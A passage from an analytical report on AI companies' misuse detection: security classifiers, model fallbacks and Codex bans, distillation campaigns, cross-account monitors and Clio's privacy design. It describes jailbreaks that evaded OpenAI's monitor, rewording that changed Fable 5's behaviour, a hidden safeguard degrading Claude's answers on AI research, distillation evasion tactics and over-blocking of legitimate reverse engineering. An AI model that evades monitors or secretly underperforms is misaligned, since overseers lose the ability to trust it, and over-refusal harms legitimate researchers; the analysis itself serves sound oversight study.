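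A classifier that reads only the proposal cannot resolve a case like that, however carefully Anthropic writes its rules. Better training data can teach it that giraffes are harmless, but a well-intentioned virologist and a malicious one may send the same text. To help only the well-intentioned one, Anthropic needs evidence about the person. Vetted access for biologists, covered in a later section, is based on this idea.

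## Security research and reverse engineering

In computer security, a defender and an attacker often write the same program. People usually prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it, and whoever repairs the flaw can rerun that code to check the repair. Wording is therefore an even poorer guide to intent than it is in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may need the same knowledge but eventually do different things with it in a laboratory. In October and November 2026, several people reported that OpenAI had warned or banned them after they used its programming tool, Codex, to take apart devices they owned or to check their own code.

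### Shared words and shared steps

Most security tasks have both a protective and a harmful use.

| Task | Why a defender does it | Why an attacker does it |
|---|---|---|
| Search a program for flaws | To repair them | To find a way in |
| Write code that exploits a flaw | To convince the maker and test the repair | To break in |
| Compare a program before and after a security update | To check that the update works | To attack people who haven't installed it |
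| Read the software inside a camera or television | To learn what it sends to the manufacturer | To find a password that works on every unit |

The two columns differ in whether the person has permission and what they do with the result. A request rarely contains good evidence of either. Users can write that they own the server they want to test, but a thief can write the same thing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy forbids looking for flaws in other people's systems without permission but does not rule out research on one's own. The classifier can't distinguish these cases because its only evidence is the task.

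Even proof of ownership would not show whether the owner intends harm. Televisions of the same model usually run the same software, so a flaw an owner finds in their set probably exists in the neighbours' sets too. The owner could report the flaw to the manufacturer or sell it to a criminal.

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that in June 2026, rewording a defensive request was enough to change how Fable 5 responded. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, to review the finding. She argued that what the model had done was essential to defenders, and that any attempt to stop it "would only weaken the model for defense." About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the government directive that followed. The letter described Fable 5's protections as so aggressive that security workers had joked about them on launch day.

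### The classifier of July 2026

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour Amazon researchers had found. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, with the usual fallback to Opus 4.8. It also admitted that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks". Moussouris was therefore right about the burden on legitimate work, although Anthropic did block this particular technique.

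Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase, but even a small one matters in a task as common as debugging. If a service handled 10 million harmless coding requests a day, a 0.1 percentage point rise in the false positive rate would produce 10,000 more false positives daily.

Blocking this use of Fable 5 probably improved safety only modestly, since people could have used other models to find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could also write the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic could reply that the block was part of its safety margin.

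Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* has since described the boundary in more detail. On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, people can still have Claude scan source code for flaws, but searching for flaws in a binary (the finished program that a computer runs) may trigger a fallback to Opus 4.8. Penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission, may also trigger the fallback.

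Whether someone has a program's source code or only its binary serves partly as a proxy signal for permission. A program's authors have its source code, while an outsider often has only the binary. But a lot of important software is open source, so an attacker can read the code as easily as its authors can. The owner of a printer or a television usually can't get the source code at all. A rule based on this signal is therefore lenient towards some attackers and strict towards many people who want to examine something they bought.

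### OpenAI's switch to a weaker model

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began sending some suspicious requests to a less capable model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, although the company had no definitive evidence that it had reached that level. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted the classifiers. It also offered $10 million in credits for work on defensive tools, according to Fortune (2026).

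OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes two-stage monitoring similar to Anthropic's. A fast classifier first flags cybersecurity content, with a threshold set to catch at least 90% of it. A reasoning model then sorts the flagged content into categories, two of which count as dangerous: harmful actions against other people's systems, and "high risk dual use" work, such as complex exploits or an AI agent's search for flaws.

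OpenAI tested the second stage on examples that experts had labelled by hand.

| What the monitor checked | Dangerous examples caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63 of every 100 prompts the monitor flagged, and 76 of every 100 responses, were not dangerous by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI said it had accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity.

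OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so these rates do not describe ordinary traffic. The false positive rate can't be calculated from them alone, because it also depends on how many of the examples were dangerous. If one in ten was, the identity from the first section gives a false positive rate of about 15% for prompts and 31% for responses. Most real requests are much easier to classify, which would lower the false positive rate, but dangerous ones are also much rarer, which would lower precision.

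As with Anthropic's biology classifier, some flags on legitimate users count as correct, because a researcher who develops a complex exploit with permission is still doing high-risk dual-use work. The precision figures would be even lower if only flags on people with bad intentions counted as correct.

Meanwhile, skilled testers submitted 132 confirmed examples that the monitor had wrongly let through, and found six jailbreaks that worked on every request in a test set. The British government's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. In February, then, the monitor was stopping some harmless work while letting determined attackers through. OpenAI has since reported that its newer models resist jailbreaks much better.

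At first, some users apparently got the weaker model without being told. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News, a subscriber reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the older GPT-5.2 was answering. It later happened again, even though the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log doesn't show why the model was switched, but the cybersecurity checks are a likely explanation. According to a message quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company planned to add notices for people whom these checks had rerouted.

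OpenAI says users may now see a message that their request needs additional safety checks, with the option to try a faster but less capable model. Some older versions show a blunter message about "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

### Refusals from Claude and bans from Codex

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a program or device works without its plans or source code. It used to require a lot of skill and patience. In the autumn of 2026, a free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made it much easier by connecting Claude Code or Codex to the software that specialists use. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, published by 404 Media on November 10, that people used the tool to revive gadgets that their manufacturers had abandoned, install new operating systems on smart TVs and remove advertising that tracked them.

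According to Koebler, Claude Code users reported refusals when they asked it to decompile programs (turn a binary back into code that people can read), while Codex users reported warnings, restrictions and, in some cases, the loss of their accounts for "cyber abuse". Only Codex users reported bans over reverse engineering.

Some of the refusals that Claude users reported may have been fallbacks to another model, Opus 4.8. Cornelißen found that Anthropic's documentation describes this switch as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag." Opus 4.8 will still do the work in Claude Code. The switch is a nuisance, and some of the flags were plainly mistaken. Since September, users have reported false alarms while analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer and while reverse-engineering a retro video game.

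The Codex users lost much more. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) traced several of their posts:

- On October 12, a Chinese-speaking user said that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried Reverse Engineer Anything.
- On October 23, a user called log4j, who had worked on Samsung televisions, reported a ban that cost about $500. The user said they had never looked for flaws or exploited any.
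- On November 2, a developer reported a "Cyber Abuse" warning after using Codex to review the security of their own code.

These reports come from the users themselves, and outsiders can't check what else they asked Codex to do. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, largely supported their reports. He wrote on X on October 26 that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. The November 2 warning suggests the fix was not complete a week later. Cornelißen found no official statement from the company. OpenAI has not said how many people it wrongly warned or banned, or whether it will restore their accounts.

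The evidence suggests that the blocks come from AI companies' caution about criminal hacking. This explanation is simpler and fits better than Koebler's, which is that large AI companies protect other large companies from customers who want control of their own devices. Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses devices with AI, told 404 Media that every block he had seen on reverse engineering belonged to the "cyber" category. He thinks the companies are under pressure not to help criminal hackers and therefore err on the strict side. Decomp.wtf, a related project that Koebler mentioned, shut down in the same period, but VPNLab reports that its author was responding to objections from other hobbyists, not to an AI company.

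Classifier errors can lead to a ban when a company counts flags against an account. OpenAI said in February that it tracks each account's risk over time through "strikes", with expert reviewers for more serious cases. Counting flags is a sensible way to filter out random errors, but it does not filter out errors that a person's work repeatedly triggers.

Suppose a company reviews an account for a ban after three flagged sessions out of ten. If an ordinary programmer has a 1% chance of being mistakenly flagged in each session, and the sessions are independent, only about one in 9,000 will reach the threshold. If a harmless reverse engineer has a 50% chance, about 95% will reach it. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any rule that adds up flags. A reviewer who then reads the reverse engineer's account history will find a lot of decompiling, which may seem to confirm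 the flags.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, warns that legitimate security work may occasionally trigger a suspension. If a developer's software doesn't give each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the developer's whole organisation from the affected models. The suspension normally lasts seven days, and the organisation can ask support to end it sooner. One student's security homework could interrupt the work of everyone else using the same product. OpenAI says that its checks are "still being calibrated", and it said much the same in February.

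### Hidden and visible safeguards

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, unlike a ban, took effect without notice to the user. Its system card said that Claude would identify requests about developing the most advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them. As the previous section mentioned, Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic reversed the decision by June 11, two days after the launch. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) collects the company's statements. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback as those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic apologised for its original choice, calling it "the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

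If users get a notice every time a check fires, an abuser can learn where the boundary is by rewording a request until the notice disappears. A company that expects this has to either make the check very robust, which takes time, or widen it to cover more harmless requests. A hidden check gives abusers less information, so the company can make it narrower. Anthropic said this approach had let it release Fable 5 quickly "with very few false positives".

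When a hidden check wrongly flags someone, they get a worse answer and no explanation. They may blame their own idea, spend days looking for a bug, or publish a result that understates what the model can do. They can't rephrase the request, switch to another model or complain, because they don't know anything happened. This also hurts the company, because users can't report mistakes they don't notice. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested its claim about false positives in the usual way, by collecting complaints.

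A check that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose a visible check wrongly flags 200 researchers and each loses ten minutes, for a total of about 33 hours. A hidden check wrongly flags only ten, but each wastes a 40-hour working week before giving up, for a total of 400 hours. The hidden check makes a twentieth as many errors but wastes twelve times as many hours. It would do less harm only if each of its errors wasted less than 20 times as much time as a visible one.

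Secrecy also works less well against the people the safeguard most needs to stop. A rival AI company can test Fable 5 on problems with known answers, compare its scores with those of other models and work out when it is underperforming. An independent researcher on a monthly subscription seldom has the time or money to do this. After Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the system card, anyone who worked on language models could wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, even though the safeguard never affected the great majority of them.

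Later events suggest that the trade-off between making a check visible and keeping it narrow was partly temporary. By September, Anthropic listed the visible checks on language-model development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. If that is right, a visible check can be narrow after a company has worked on it for a few months. A company that needs a check sooner could still notify users and accept more fallbacks for a while, as Anthropic did with biology. Hiding a check is easier to defend when it only collects evidence for investigators and doesn't change the answer.

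### Who bears the cost, and what it buys

The people cybersecurity classifiers flag most are often learning to defend computers. Students practise with "capture the flag" exercises, in which they break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. Some are designed for high-school pupils. According to Anthropic's documentation, these exercises frequently trigger fallbacks to another model, often on the first request. Students can still do the exercise when their tool keeps switching models, but they may lose their coursework if they lose their account.

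Independent researchers have to plan for AI companies changing their rules. Brown says the rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model", so he is buying hardware to run models himself. He recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. Ordinary owners who want to know what data their television sends about them usually lack the computer and the skills to do the same. If they give up, there is one less check on what the manufacturer collects.

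OpenAI's tests show how much defensive work its standard safeguards prevent. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that under these safeguards the model completed only 2.4% of tasks that required writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is serious. For users with vetted access, which a later section covers, the rate was 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind that organisations commission against themselves, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%. Nearly all of this burden therefore falls on people without vetted access. OpenAI also refuses most of the dual-use help it normally allows to accounts it rates as higher risk, so a researcher wrongly given that rating gets even less help than other unvetted users.

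These safeguards address a serious danger. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive skills, gave it 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let people without an account read and change data in a widely used database system. In OpenAI's tests, the model broke through the defences of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another test in which the model escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

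A company that sold this ability to anyone with a credit card would put millions of people at risk, so some strictness about new exploits is justified, even though it blocks honest researchers. As in biology, though, the case for a block depends on how much harm the model makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. Astra adds a great deal to an attack on an up-to-date browser. It probably adds little for someone reading the software in a gas monitor, because an open-weight model can help with that, and no company can monitor or ban people who run one at home.

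A cautious company could answer that attackers split their work into small, harmless-looking steps, which OpenAI lists among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex. Reading a device's software could well be one of those steps. This is a reason to look at several requests together, but a large number of harmless requests is not evidence of an attack, and the people who make the most are often professionals. OpenAI also acknowledges that false positives increase the number of cases to review and can delay the detection of malicious people.

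A fallback is a reasonable response to this much uncertainty if the company notifies the user and lets them dispute it. A ban requires better evidence than a record full of decompiling. Codex and Claude Code run commands, so the company can often tell whether an agent worked on a file on the user's own computer or tried to log in to machines elsewhere. A login attempt may be an authorised test, but a reviewer can ask the user about it before closing the account.

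## Detection from behaviour across accounts

What a coding agent did is better evidence than the number of flagged requests. Companies can also compare accounts. If a thousand accounts send variations of one request at the same time, they are probably coordinated, regardless of their owners' location or nationality. The best-documented use of this method is against distillation.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

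In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax and only about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the companies used resellers. A reseller spreads its customers' requests over many accounts and replaces any that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

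Many of those customers probably only wanted access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers charging as little as 10% of the official price. German researchers who audited 17 resellers found that many substituted cheaper models. A service sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, while the real model scored almost 84%.

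Anthropic noticed the campaigns partly through timing and repetition. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic also published an approximate example of a repeated prompt, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. An ordinary user might send that prompt once, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

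To connect the accounts to particular companies, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, and tips from other companies that had seen the same activity, as well as behaviour. The metadata for the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff there. This evidence about who the users were helped mainly to name a group that already looked coordinated.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) extends the accusations to seven Chinese companies. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost 3 million requests a day. That averages over 800 per account, which a simple limit on each account's activity would catch.

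It would not catch what Anthropic says Moonshot did next. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Each account's activity looked like normal use because real customers had written the requests.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. In a February memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of disguised distillation through third-party services, according to TechInformed. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, as Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, a study of how well companies can detect such campaigns. All these figures come from the companies that say they were copied. Anthropic has not said how many accounts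 it investigated and cleared, or how many it linked to a campaign by mistake.

### Why behaviour is a better signal than location

Anyone can change a computer's time zone in seconds and still get the same answers from Claude, which was one weakness of the hidden marker in Claude Code. But a company that wants to copy Claude's programming ability needs many of Claude's answers to programming problems. If it asks for fewer, or hides its programming questions among requests it has no use for, it learns less for its money.

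To measure what campaigns lose by evading detection, Khilar trained a small model on the answers that each of several simulated campaigns would have collected. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the model at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did. The figure may be quite different for a real AI company, because the experiment used only one small model, which lacked the skill at first, and one mathematics test. But changing a clock involves no comparable loss.

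Behavioural signals also wrongly flag different people than nationality or IP address does. An exile with a Russian passport, or a subscriber in Lagos who shares an IP address with a thousand strangers, has no particular reason to send ten thousand versions of one prompt. People who automate their work might, so they make up more of the false positives. Some of them will lose a lot if a company closes their account, but their nationality doesn't put them at risk, and many could change how they work or explain it.

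Anthropic still uses cruder signals against distillation. In 2026 it began preventing developers from altering the earlier parts of a conversation in which Claude has reasoned. On several models, this restriction covers only developer accounts created on or after August 31, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. Account age is a proxy signal, so the restriction also affects honest developers with new accounts. The burden on them is fairly small because they lose some flexibility but keep their accounts, which makes a weak signal easier to justify here than it would be for a ban.

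### Combining signals

Most investigations rely on several signals. A company can combine them the way the simple classifier described earlier combines words. The company starts with the odds that an account is abusive, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each signal. This ratio is the signal's frequency among abusive accounts divided by its frequency among legitimate ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 1,000 is abusive, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 999. Half of abusive accounts send a prompt that hundreds of other accounts also send, compared with 0.5% of legitimate ones, so this signal is 100 times as common among abusive accounts. A tenth of abusive accounts pay with a card reported stolen, compared with 0.2% of legitimate ones, so this signal is 50 times as common. The repeated prompt alone raises the chance of abuse to about 9%, and the stolen card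 alone to about 5%. If the two signals are independent within each group, together they raise the odds to 5,000 to 999, or a chance of about 83%.

Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Among legitimate users, for example, those who send the repeated prompt must be no more likely than others to have a stolen card. That is plausible here, because running an evaluation doesn't make someone more likely to have one.

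A VPN, a foreign payment card and a clock that doesn't match the internet address are unlikely to be independent signals. A VPN often causes the clock mismatch directly. Someone who has moved abroad may also keep their old card and use a VPN to read the news from home, so the move alone can produce all three signals.

Suppose that each of the three signals appears in half of abusive accounts and 5% of legitimate ones. Each ratio is then 10, and multiplying all three gives 1,000, which suggests a 50% chance of abuse. But suppose that all three signals appear together in 40% of abusive accounts and 4% of legitimate ones, which belong to people who live between countries. The two calculations compare as follows for a service with a million accounts.

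| Accounts with all three signals | Abusive | Legitimate | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if the signals were independent | 125 | 125 | 50% |
| Actual number | 400 | 39,960 | 1% |

The correct ratio for the combination is 40% divided by 4%, or 10, the same as for the VPN alone, so the second and third signals add no evidence. A company that multiplied the three signals' ratios would wrongly think it had strong evidence against almost 40,000 people who split their time between countries.

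Behavioural signals can mislead in the same way. A university team that tests Claude from ten accounts may use one prompt template, one payment card and one schedule. Anthropic described the same signs in DeepSeek's case, but here a single harmless cause explains all three. The safest approach is to measure how often known legitimate accounts show all three together, instead of multiplying the rates for each sign.

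### How accurate the monitors are

Some misuse cannot be detected from any single conversation. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that when somebody splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, a monitor has to store and connect information from separate places. Researchers have since tested several ways to do this.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a detector that examines requests in batches of 1,500. It converts each request into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then flags the batch if the difference between its distribution of points and that of past legitimate traffic is unusually large. The detector flagged 0.3% of legitimate batches. It caught every batch that consisted only of distillation requests, 93.7% of batches in which a tenth of requests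 were for distillation, and 59% when the share was a twentieth.

Those tests used laboratory collections of text, which, unlike real traffic, don't change from week to week. Khilar ran the same kind of detector on real chatbot conversations, with a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 1%, and the actual rate was 11.6%.

Khilar's own monitor looks for accounts that move together. It works in four steps:

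1. It summarises the topics of each account's requests as a numerical fingerprint.
2. It compares the fingerprint with the previous four weeks of traffic, so that a topic doesn't count as suspicious just because it is popular.
3. It picks out the group of accounts whose requests depart from the norm most similarly.
4. It compares that group with the most similar-looking groups from past weeks, and raises an alarm if the new group stands out more than almost all of them.

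Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts, each about as active as an ordinary user. On 17 weeks of conversations not used in the design, three versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. In earlier tests, monitors that checked one account at a time caught essentially nothing. This is the best public evidence that comparing accounts can reveal campaigns that individual checks miss.

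The 2% is the share of tests without a campaign that raised an alarm, not a false positive rate for users. A company that tests all its traffic together once a week would get about one false alarm a year. If it divided its users into 1,000 groups and tested each group weekly, it would get about 20 false alarms a week, and each could put many innocent accounts under suspicion.

A bigger problem is that the simulated campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts under examination, and real campaigns would probably make up a much smaller share. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Even the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February case would be only 2.4% of a service with a million accounts, and Anthropic probably has far more than that, since it banned more than 11 million in the first half of 2026.

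Behaviour seems to work better for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set. That test was generous because it set the threshold with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known. But an investigator might work in a similar way, starting with a few accounts identified through a shared payment card or a tip from another company, then looking for others that behave the same way.

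The evidence is more discouraging for misuse split into small requests. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies that were supposed to wrongly deny no more than 1% of harmless requests of the same kind. Every policy either failed to stop the misuse or broke that limit. Their analysis suggests that a defence works only if the company can tell which requests come from the same person. This is a strong argument for some form of lasting identity, though it need not be a legal name.

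An account doesn't reliably identify one person when resellers are involved. Anthropic's September report describes one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom wanted a grant application for virus research. A reviewer who treated the account as one person would have mixed that customer's work with the other customers'.

### Innocent groups that look coordinated

Khilar's monitor detects unusual coordination rather than distillation itself, and many harmless groups also coordinate. For example, hundreds of students may work on the same problems before a homework deadline. As a harder test, Khilar simulated people running a standard set of mathematics questions from three or ten accounts. One version of the monitor flagged these harmless evaluations in 87% or 88% of weeks, about as often as it flagged simple distillation (86%).

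Better software can't distinguish distillers from innocent evaluators if the two groups behave identically. Suppose that evaluators who look exactly like distillers are active in half of all weeks, and that the company accepts false alarms in at most 1% of weeks. Any test must flag the evaluators as often as the distillers. If it flags a share q of such groups, it raises false alarms in at least q/2 of all weeks. So q can be at most 2%, and the company misses at least 98% of the distillers.

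Four kinds of innocent user seem most at risk. The last column of the table lists evidence that a reviewer could look for.

| User | Resemblance to a campaign | Possible evidence of innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Team that evaluates models | Same questions from several accounts | Published tests, an employer who can confirm the work |
| Academic who collects data | Thousands of templated requests in a few days | A study plan, an end date |
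| Business with heavy automation | High volume, fixed instructions | Long payment history, a product that uses the answers |
| Staff in a shared office | One address, one card, the same hours | Varied requests |

Independent researchers have particular reason to worry, because their work often requires repeated prompting. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's study of South Asian languages, for example, needed 6,000 prompts per model. If AI companies banned everyone who prompted their models this way, outsiders could no longer measure the companies' false positives.

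The best remedy is to ask before banning, though a university can confirm that it is running a study much more easily than an exile can prove that they are not a spy. Khilar also recommends that people review the monitor's alarms before a company acts on them. When the monitor caught a simulated campaign, almost all the accounts it flagged belonged to that campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. Reviewers therefore get a useful but incomplete list. In a real service, where a much smaller share of accounts are abusive, the list would probably contain more innocent accounts.

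### What the method has to read

Checking an internet address reveals nothing about a conversation, but a monitor that compares requests has to process everyone's text and keep some record of it long enough to detect a pattern. Khilar's monitor needs the previous four weeks of traffic as a reference and at least eight weeks of past results to set its threshold. Collecting better evidence about abusers therefore takes some privacy from every user, including the great majority whom the company never suspects.

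Once an investigation starts, people may read the text closely. Anthropic's September report describes the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans in the virus grant application. According to the same report, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them "ordinary civilian science". Anthropic chose whose conversations to examine using a proxy signal, the institution a scientist worked for. The content cleared most of these scientists of suspicion, but only after a person or a model had looked at their unpublished work.

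Anthropic argues that classifiers alone can't make advanced biology safe, and that it also needs to store enough data to spot misuse. That argument is reasonable for a model that could help make a weapon, but weaker for distillation, where the harm is mostly commercial. Anthropic also argues, however, that copied models lack Claude's safeguards and that hostile governments could use them.

Resellers collect even more, because they see every prompt that passes through their servers. Several Chinese developers told Qian that selling these records was the resellers' real business. Anthropic reports that it found names, email addresses and company data in conversations that Chinese AI companies had fed into Claude. The people who wrote those conversations had often used a different model and did not know that Anthropic could read their words.

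### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic has tried to reduce the privacy cost with a system called Clio, which finds patterns in conversations while hiding individuals. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how the research version works:

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
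2. Another model turns these short summaries into numbers, and an algorithm groups the ones with similar meanings.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each remaining group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that might identify a person or a small organisation.
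6. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and staff explore them on a map without seeing the conversations.

A user who asks for help with a divorce might be grouped with thousands of others who asked about family law. The third step would remove any group with only a few people in it. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so a company could afford to run such a system on a large share of its traffic.

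Tamkin and colleagues checked the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained private information that could identify a person or a small group. The figure fell to about 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the group descriptions. A model made these judgments, but it was right 98% of the time on a separate set of difficult examples.

These protections carry no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations. They extracted the medical histories of up to 65% of their targets by planting conversations of their own. The attacker needed to know the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had to be able to read Clio's output.

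In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use results from the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results alone, and they failed in two weeks of trying, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic did not hire anyone to test an attack with planted conversations, which it considers impractical because an attacker would not know when to plant them and few would survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to a study might know its design, and that abusers already send Claude huge numbers of automated conversations. The distillation campaigns support the second point. For an ordinary user, though, the risk from the published results still seems low.

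### What Clio found about classifiers and languages

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how worrying each of 500,000 conversations was, and Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations where Claude's ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, perhaps because so many personal details resembled an attempt to track someone. They had also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of creatures in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons.

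The classifiers also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Anthropic can use these examples to see where to improve, but can't calculate an error rate from them. The examples also depend on Claude's ratings being right. On a sample of 200 conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers, which is good but doesn't rule out errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

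Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio sorted conversations into the right broad topic 92.7% of the time in Georgian, the lowest rate of the 15 languages tested, and 95.4% of the time in English, the highest. The small gap is encouraging, but the test left out languages such as Persian and Igbo and used harmless conversations that Claude had written. On invented conversations about harmful topics, accuracy fell to 84% overall, partly because the examples were poorer, and the paper doesn't break that figure down by language. These results therefore don't show whether a Georgian speaker is more likely than an English speaker to come under suspicion.

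Clio has a clear advantage over the signals in earlier sections because it groups people by what they ask for, and it did not support analysis by geography when Anthropic described it in 2024.

### The version for investigators

To find abuse, Anthropic runs a version of Clio that drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that this version's results can be linked to individual accounts and that only a small number of authorised staff can see them. Anthropic needs some link to accounts because it can't ban a spam network without knowing which accounts belong to it.

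The investigators' version of Clio has caught abuse that checks on individual conversations would miss. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling Claude. It is less useful for rare dangers, such as one person seeking help with a weapon, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

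In 2024 Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically on the basis of a Clio group, and authorised staff could read the conversations first. This protection matters because Anthropic warns in an appendix that Clio's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm, and if Claude is asked to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one. A reviewer who sees an alarming title may read the conversations less generously.

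The Imperial College audit does not cover any of this, and Anthropic's description of the tested risks explicitly excludes its own internal use of Clio. The strongest public evidence for Clio's privacy therefore concerns the version that outsiders see, while a user under suspicion has to rely on Anthropic's rules about staff access.

### A journalist's confidential material

Suppose a reporter uploads leaked personnel files from a spyware company and asks Claude to find out who approved a sale. The files are full of names and personal details, which may have been why résumés confused the classifiers. The files may also contain passwords or code. The conversation could easily be flagged even though the reporter is exposing surveillance.

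In the research version of Clio, the reporter would be fairly safe. Their request would either be grouped under a broad topic, such as document analysis, or be left out because too few people had made similar requests. The investigators' version has no minimum group size to protect unusual conversations, and leaked documents are nearly always unusual. An authorised employee could trace the result to the account and read the files. The employee might quickly see that the work was legitimate, but they would already have seen the leaked material, breaking any promise the reporter had made to keep it within the newsroom.

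Some organisations can reduce this risk through agreements that prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. Clio excluded certain trusted customers with such agreements. A large newspaper might be able to get one, but a freelancer with an ordinary subscription probably can't. The agreements may also become harder to get, because Anthropic now lists their abuse among the ways state-linked researchers evade its controls.

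Buying access from a reseller would be much worse. The login software company Okta found that some people use resellers for anonymity, since many resellers accept cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details. But the reseller can read everything its customers send, and may sell it. A reporter who uses a reseller to hide their name from Anthropic gives the leaked files to an unknown business with no duty to protect them.

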